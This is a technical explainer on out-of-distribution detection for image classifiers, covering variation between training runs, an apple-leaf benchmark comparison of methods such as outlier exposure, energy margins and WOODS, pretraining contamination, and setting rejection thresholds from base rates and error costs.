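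If the detector rejects too many shifted images, the mix of styles in the pool needs adjusting, or the training method has to accommodate known classes in new styles, as SCONE does. If it accepts them but the classifier mislabels them, a lower $\lambda$, fewer outliers per batch and more varied labelled images may help.

### Variation across training runs

Training the same network twice gives different results because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. The variation can be much larger on hard tests than on easy ones. For Medix on house numbers, the reported spread in FPR95 was 0.02 points with matching sources and 1.2 points with a new source. The spread for WOODS with a new source was 2.7 points.

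If these spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the standard error of the difference between WOODS and Medix is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2 + 1.2^2}{5}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

Medix's 28-point lead in FPR95 is therefore not due to chance. Its lead in AUROC is 0.5 points, about the same as its standard error, so the two methods may be equally good by that measure. The differences in FPR95 among outlier exposure, energy margins and WOODS in that test are also too small to rank them.

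The limited size of the test set adds further error, which repeating the training doesn't remove. With 1,000 OOD images and an FPR95 of 20%, the standard error from sampling is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points.

A gain smaller than the variation between runs is not evidence of improvement. If the results vary widely, the learning rate and any step that selects outliers during training are the first things to check. Some of the repeated runs should also use a different sample of outliers. If changing the sample affects the results much more than changing the starting weights does, the sample is too small or too uneven.

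### An applied comparison on apple leaves

Most of these results come from small benchmark images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves that were healthy or had one of four diseases. Every method used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of images from unknown classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The test outliers came from three other datasets.

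The table gives balanced accuracy on the leaves, then AUROC / FPR95 for each test set, all in percent. The first three methods use no outliers. "Separate outputs" replaces softmax with a yes-or-no output for each class, so all five outputs can be low at once.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 93.4 | 48.2 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 94.2 | 41.5 / 100.0 |
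| Energy score, no retraining | 93.4 | 51.6 / 99.5 | 77.7 / 95.6 | 40.4 / 99.6 |
| Separate outputs | 94.2 | 75.1 / 90.4 | 84.4 / 66.0 | 79.4 / 74.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 / 55.1 | 93.3 / 27.6 | 82.6 / 84.7 |
| Energy margins | 92.3 | 93.8 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 23.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 |
| WOODS, half the pool OOD | 91.6 | 77.7 / 85.8 | 87.4 / 59.7 | 76.2 / 84.7 |
| Added class | 94.4 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.1 |

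The added class detected nearly all the outliers, with no loss of accuracy. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers. However, outlier exposure and energy margins used the same 1,600 images and also require the user to know that these are outliers. The comparison is also less fair because the added-class network trained with outliers from the start, while the other two methods fine-tuned an already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate.

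Near-perfect scores also suggest that the test was easy. Every ID image shows an apple leaf, so a detector can reject cars, textures and flowers even if it has learned nothing about disease. Li and colleagues found that an added class worked only for unknown classes similar to the training outliers, but their known classes were keyboards and porcupines, which are much less alike than apple leaves are. Apple leaves with an unfamiliar disease would make a better near-OOD test, which Shah could create by leaving one of the four diseases out of training.

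Among the methods without outliers, separate outputs did surprisingly well. On flowers, their FPR95 was ten points lower than that of outlier exposure, although their AUROC was three points lower. The features of the ordinary classifier also held more information than its outputs. Distance to the five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers, and 98% after fine-tuning with energy margins. (Shah's text gives 58% for the top probability on flowers, which is almost exactly 100 minus the 41.5 in the table, so one of the two may come from a score with the wrong sign.)

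For most methods, cars were about as hard to tell from leaves as flowers were, even though flowers look more like leaves to a person. The labels "near" and "far" are therefore only a guess about which images will be hard for a network.

Shah set the energy margins at the median energies of held-out leaves and held-out outliers under the original classifier, which is simpler than searching over many values. WOODS was harder to train. In early training attempts, one of its penalty weights grew past 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable after Shah made the penalties adjust more slowly, allowed 10% of ID images to be rejected instead of 5%, and capped the weights at 5. Shah reports no repeated runs and tuned each method only lightly, so the smaller differences in the table may not persist with more runs or tuning.

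### Large benchmarks and pretrained networks

Outlier exposure is no longer the best method on large benchmarks. It improved near-OOD detection only slightly in the 200-class ImageNet test by Wan and colleagues, and on all 1,000 classes it did worse than Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured accuracy as well as detection in its harder test, which had 100 known ImageNet classes. RecOE reached 78.9% accuracy and outlier exposure reached 77.3%.

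*RankOOD* (2025) follows OpenOOD in grouping methods by whether they score an ordinary classifier, change the training without outliers, or train on outliers. The grouping matters when reading a leaderboard, because the rank of a method that trains on outliers may be due to the additional images.

Several recent papers argue against using outliers at all. *GAFD-CC* (2025) objects that training with them can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier it was trained on and takes a lot of computing. *BootOOD* argues that even a carefully chosen pool of outliers may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD task. Both papers propose methods that need no outliers, so they have a reason to stress these problems, but the new-source results above support the concern about bias.

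Large pretrained networks are another alternative. Li and colleagues measured FPR95 on a hard set of unknown ImageNet classes, using the top probability as the score. It was 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.2% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. That is 21 points lower without an outlier loss, but more than half of the unknown images are still accepted as known. They did not add outlier exposure to these large networks, so their results don't show how much it would help.

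Pretraining also complicates the check for new sources. Some of the best networks in the comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the unknown classes in this test. These networks had much higher AUROC than others with similar accuracy. A developer who starts from a pretrained network therefore has to look for the test's unknown classes in both the pretraining data and the outlier pool.

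### When OOD images are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of OOD images, but a deployed classifier may receive few. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%, meaning it accepts 20% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

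The detector rejects 575 images, but only 80 of them (about 14%) are OOD. The rest are ordinary cars and trucks. The detector is still useful, because the OOD share among accepted images falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But with so many false alarms, whoever checks the rejected images may stop checking carefully.

Lowering the FPR95 hardly increases the share of rejections that are correct. Even at 0%, the detector would reject 100 OOD images and the same 495 ID images, so 17% of its rejections would be correct. The false alarms come from the threshold, which rejects 5% of ID images by definition. If 10% of the images were OOD, the original detector would reject 800 OOD and 450 ID images, and 64% of its rejections would be correct.

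### Setting the threshold from costs

The 95% threshold is a convention for comparing methods, and a user should choose a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $c_r$ be the cost of rejecting an ID image, such as a few minutes of someone's time, and $c_a$ the cost of accepting an OOD image. Rejecting image $x$ is cheaper on average when

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x)\,c_a > P(\text{ID} \mid x)\,c_r$$

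By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c_r}{c_a}$$

where $\pi$ is now the OOD share of the incoming images. If $\pi$ is 1% and a missed OOD image costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the right side is 99/50, or about 2. The detector should then reject any image that is at least twice as common among OOD images as among ID images.

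Nobody knows these densities for real images, so the user tries several thresholds on held-out images and adds up the costs. The next table shows these totals for the 10,000 images above, with invented error rates for the other thresholds. The unit of cost is one wrongly rejected ID image, and the last three columns each use a different value of $c_a$.

| ID images accepted | ID rejected | OOD accepted | $c_a = 10$ | $c_a = 50$ | $c_a = 100$ |
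|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detector) | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 40 | **499** | 2,099 | 4,099 |
| 95% | 495 | 20 | 695 | **1,495** | 2,495 |
| 90% | 990 | 12 | 1,110 | 1,590 | **2,190** |

Moving from 99% to 95% catches 20 more OOD images but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 20 for each extra image caught. Moving from 95% to 90% catches only eight more, with about 62 false alarms for each. The 90% threshold is worth using if missing an OOD image is worse than raising about 62 false alarms.

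The OOD share has to be estimated by checking a random sample of recent images. If 10 of 1,000 are OOD, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With $c_a = 50$, the 99% and 95% thresholds cost almost the same at the low end of that range, and the 90% threshold costs least at the high end. Checking a larger sample before choosing the threshold may therefore reduce the cost more than improving the detector would.

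The error rates in the table should be measured on OOD images from a source that did not supply the outlier pool, since testing on the pool's own source would underestimate the share of OOD images that go undetected. The ID images should be recent, because a threshold that rejects 5% of trucks in summer may reject far more of them in snow.
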